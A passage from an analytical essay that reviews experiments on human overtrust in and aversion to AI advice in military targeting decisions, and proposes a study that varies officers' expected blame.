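### Advice that users cannot check

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which nobody took part as military personnel. The first used 135 students, who worked with a life-sized humanoid robot or a projection of it, and the second used 423 American adults online. Participants had no picture to look at when the machine contradicted them.

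Each participant flew an imaginary drone to 12 places. At each one, eight aerial photographs appeared for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random. The participant then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile or withdraw.

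| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Kept their answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Correct first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct final answers when the robot had disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The fall in accuracy means that many people changed a right answer to a wrong one. They were unsure to begin with, rating their confidence at about 55 out of 100 on average. Those who kept their answers had been more confident than those who changed them. A robot that looked and moved like a person had only slightly more influence than a plain machine that showed its answer as text.

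People changed their minds less readily if they had first identified the target as civilians. Holbrook and colleagues infer that users might resist wrong advice to kill more than wrong advice to hold fire. Before the task, the researchers had shown participants pictures of children and of drone strike damage, which may have strengthened this resistance.

Participants had good reason to take the task seriously, and the robot told them that it could be wrong and that the decisions were theirs. But the researchers did not say who would be held responsible for civilian deaths, and participants never learned which of their decisions had been right.

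### Advice from a machine or from a person

In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American cadets work with an assistant for three months before testing its influence on them. The cadets were taking a course in military strategy and worked in a simulated command centre, where the assistant gathered intelligence and checked targets. The assistant was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21.

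The cadets then faced a dilemma about a war. They had five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians, with about 6 million deaths, to sacrificing all the civilians to save the soldiers, with about 4 million. After their first choice, the assistant advised them in writing to minimise total deaths, which meant killing the civilians. Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot assistant changed their answer, as did ten of the 21 with a human one. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths. Of the 30 who had changed their answer, 28 changed it again, and 16 returned to their first choice.

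The human group was small, so the similar results for robot and human don't prove that the two were equally persuasive. The study also had no group without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answer just because the researchers asked the question again. More important for the captain, the cadets' dilemma had no correct answer. They were deciding which lives to put first, whereas she has to establish a fact about a building.

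The cadets also explained their choices in writing, which is a mild form of accountability. At most 8 per cent of the explanations contained anything like "just following" the adviser. One cadet wrote that killing only civilians "would make me a monster", which concerns guilt more than punishment. The researchers did not ask how a superior would judge the choice.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, comes closest to the captain's job. It used a replica of a real targeting system, built for the study, in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reproduced by the security specialist Bruce Schneier in *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary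 Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, and that giving them more detailed information removed the difference.

Blame might explain the preference. An officer facing an inquiry could share the blame with a human analyst but not with software. The University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, lists "accountability gaps" as one reason decision-makers might rely more on people. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's account reports a test of that reason. The effect of extra detail suggests another explanation, that participants approved less because they could not see the basis for the software's advice. But detail would also help an officer defend a decision, so the effect fits both explanations.

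The finding is about a difference between two sources, so participants may still have approved many of the strikes that software recommended. It also seems to conflict with the anonymous accounts of Israeli officers approving Lavender's targets in about twenty seconds. According to the West Point paper, those early reports were probably wrong, and the results reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. Even if the reports were right, they could be consistent with the finding, because participants in an experiment have no queue of targets and no commander waiting for more.

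### Why the results differ

| Study | Participants' own evidence | Warning about the advice | Response | Expected blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What is Human in Judgment?* (236 cadets) | A picture of the aircraft | Some advisers still in testing | Rarely followed wrong AI advice | Absent |
| Dobos and colleagues (81 cadets) | Footage of the person | Labels could be wrong | No significant effect | Discussed, but not varied |
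| Holbrook and colleagues (558 civilians) | Memory of a brief image | The robot could be wrong | Usually gave way when it disagreed | Absent |
| Tossell and colleagues (62 cadets) | Their own values | None reported | About half moved towards the first advice | Absent |
| *Black Box Warfare* (2,015 military personnel) | Intelligence on the target | None reported | Approved fewer strikes on AI advice than on human advice | Named as a possible reason, with no reported test |

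The evidence participants could see probably explains most of the gap between the cadets and the drone operators. The West Point study's public sample was civilian, like the drone operators, which helps separate the effect of evidence from that of military background. Assuming that sample's first answers were right about half the time, as they were during practice, its members gave way in roughly a third of the easy rounds in which wrong AI advice contradicted them. In the drone task, where nobody could look again, civilians gave way in about three fifths to two thirds of disagreements. The comparison is rough because the tasks also differ in other ways.

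Seeing a machine make a mistake seems to matter more than being warned that it can. The Australian cadets and the drone operators both knew that the machine could be wrong, but only the cadets could catch its mistakes. The captain is somewhere between the two groups, because she can open the log but cannot see inside the building and may never learn who was there.

Whether the advice came from a human or a machine had no clear effect at West Point or in the three-month study, but it did matter to the Israeli participants, who were judging strikes that could kill civilians. People may care more about the source when they cannot check the advice and a mistake would be serious. No single experiment has varied both conditions, so this is a guess.

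The machines' advice was also unusually inaccurate. In the West Point, Australian and drone experiments, the researchers made the advice right only about half the time, so participants lost nothing by ignoring it. The captain's software is correct for nine buildings in ten. An officer who treated it the way the Australian cadets treated their labels would reject much good advice, and these experiments reveal little about how officers use a machine that is usually right.

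### Mistakes without an inquiry

Participants in all these experiments faced no formal penalty for being wrong. Their choices therefore show roughly what people do when they care about accuracy, and perhaps about imaginary victims, but have no career at stake. An officer who expects an inquiry might decide differently.

The labels had no effect on the Australian cadets, but those cadets did not have to explain their decisions to a board, so the finding cannot rule out an effect on cadets who do. A cadet who expected to explain why he shot a man with a camera might have waited for a better view, or followed a label he did not believe so that he would have a defence.

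A headquarters may also log the captain's override, whereas a West Point cadet who rejected a correct identification could forget about it. None of the experiments let participants stop and check another source, such as the drone operator's log. Students' checking improved when earlier researchers made them justify their performance, so fear of an inquiry might have its largest effect on checking, which these experiments did not measure.

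Participants may still have expected some blame. The American cadets took part through their courses, and training staff supported the Australians throughout. Some may have worried about looking incompetent in front of people who would later grade them, but nobody asked them about this. Their choices are also a poor guide to how responsible they felt, as the Belgian drone experiments showed.

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend telling future participants more about the stakes, partly to see whether they shift blame onto the technology. That would be useful, but a briefing about dead civilians could raise guilt and fear of punishment at the same time.

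### An experiment that would vary expected blame

A direct test could present serving targeting officers with the case of the captain's building. Each officer would read the evidence, write down how likely the building is to be a command post, see the software's advice to strike and then decide whether to strike. The researchers would choose cases so that, given all the evidence, the software had a 43 per cent chance of being right in some and a 60 per cent chance in others.

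Researchers would randomly assign the officers to one of four review rules. The first group would hear that nobody would review individual decisions. In the second group, a panel of retired officers would question those whose strikes had killed civilians. In the third, the panel would question those who had overridden correct advice, and in the fourth it would examine both mistakes. The hearings would actually take place, and each officer questioned would receive a written assessment.

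With the invented costs used earlier for the captain's threshold, the first three groups should behave like this:

| What the panel reviews | Software has a 43% chance of being right | Software has a 60% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Override | Follow |
| Strikes that killed civilians | Override | Override |
| Overrides of correct advice | Follow | Follow |

The differences between groups would be less clear with real officers, but their direction would still be informative. The fourth group would show whether reviewing both mistakes restores the balance or only makes everyone more cautious.

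After deciding, the officers would rate how severely they thought a superior would treat each mistake, how responsible they felt and how likely they thought the software was to be right. The researchers would also record whether each officer had opened the log. If officers in the third group followed the software in the 43 per cent cases while still judging it probably wrong, expected blame would have changed their decision without any automation bias. If they also rated the software as more likely to be right, fear of blame might have changed what they believed. In other cases the software would advise holding fire, for which the threshold model predicts a different pattern.

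The study would have to be large. Suppose 30 per cent of officers followed the software in a 43 per cent case without review, and 45 per cent did so when they expected questions about overrides. With one decision from each officer, the researchers would need about 163 officers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Four groups would require about 650 officers, fewer than a third of the number in the Israeli experiments.

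A version for commanders would ask colonels to read the software's test results and decide whether to authorise it. A panel would review either the deaths the software contributed to or the attacks it might have prevented. Some of the captains could also be told that their colonel had approved the system. If those captains then expected less blame and followed more of the software's doubtful advice, the colonel's approval would have worked as protection for them.

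No ethics committee would let the panel damage a career, so the experiment could produce only a weak version of the consequences an officer fears after a real strike. Even that would work only if officers believed the hearings would happen, so the researchers would have to hold some early enough for other officers to hear about them.
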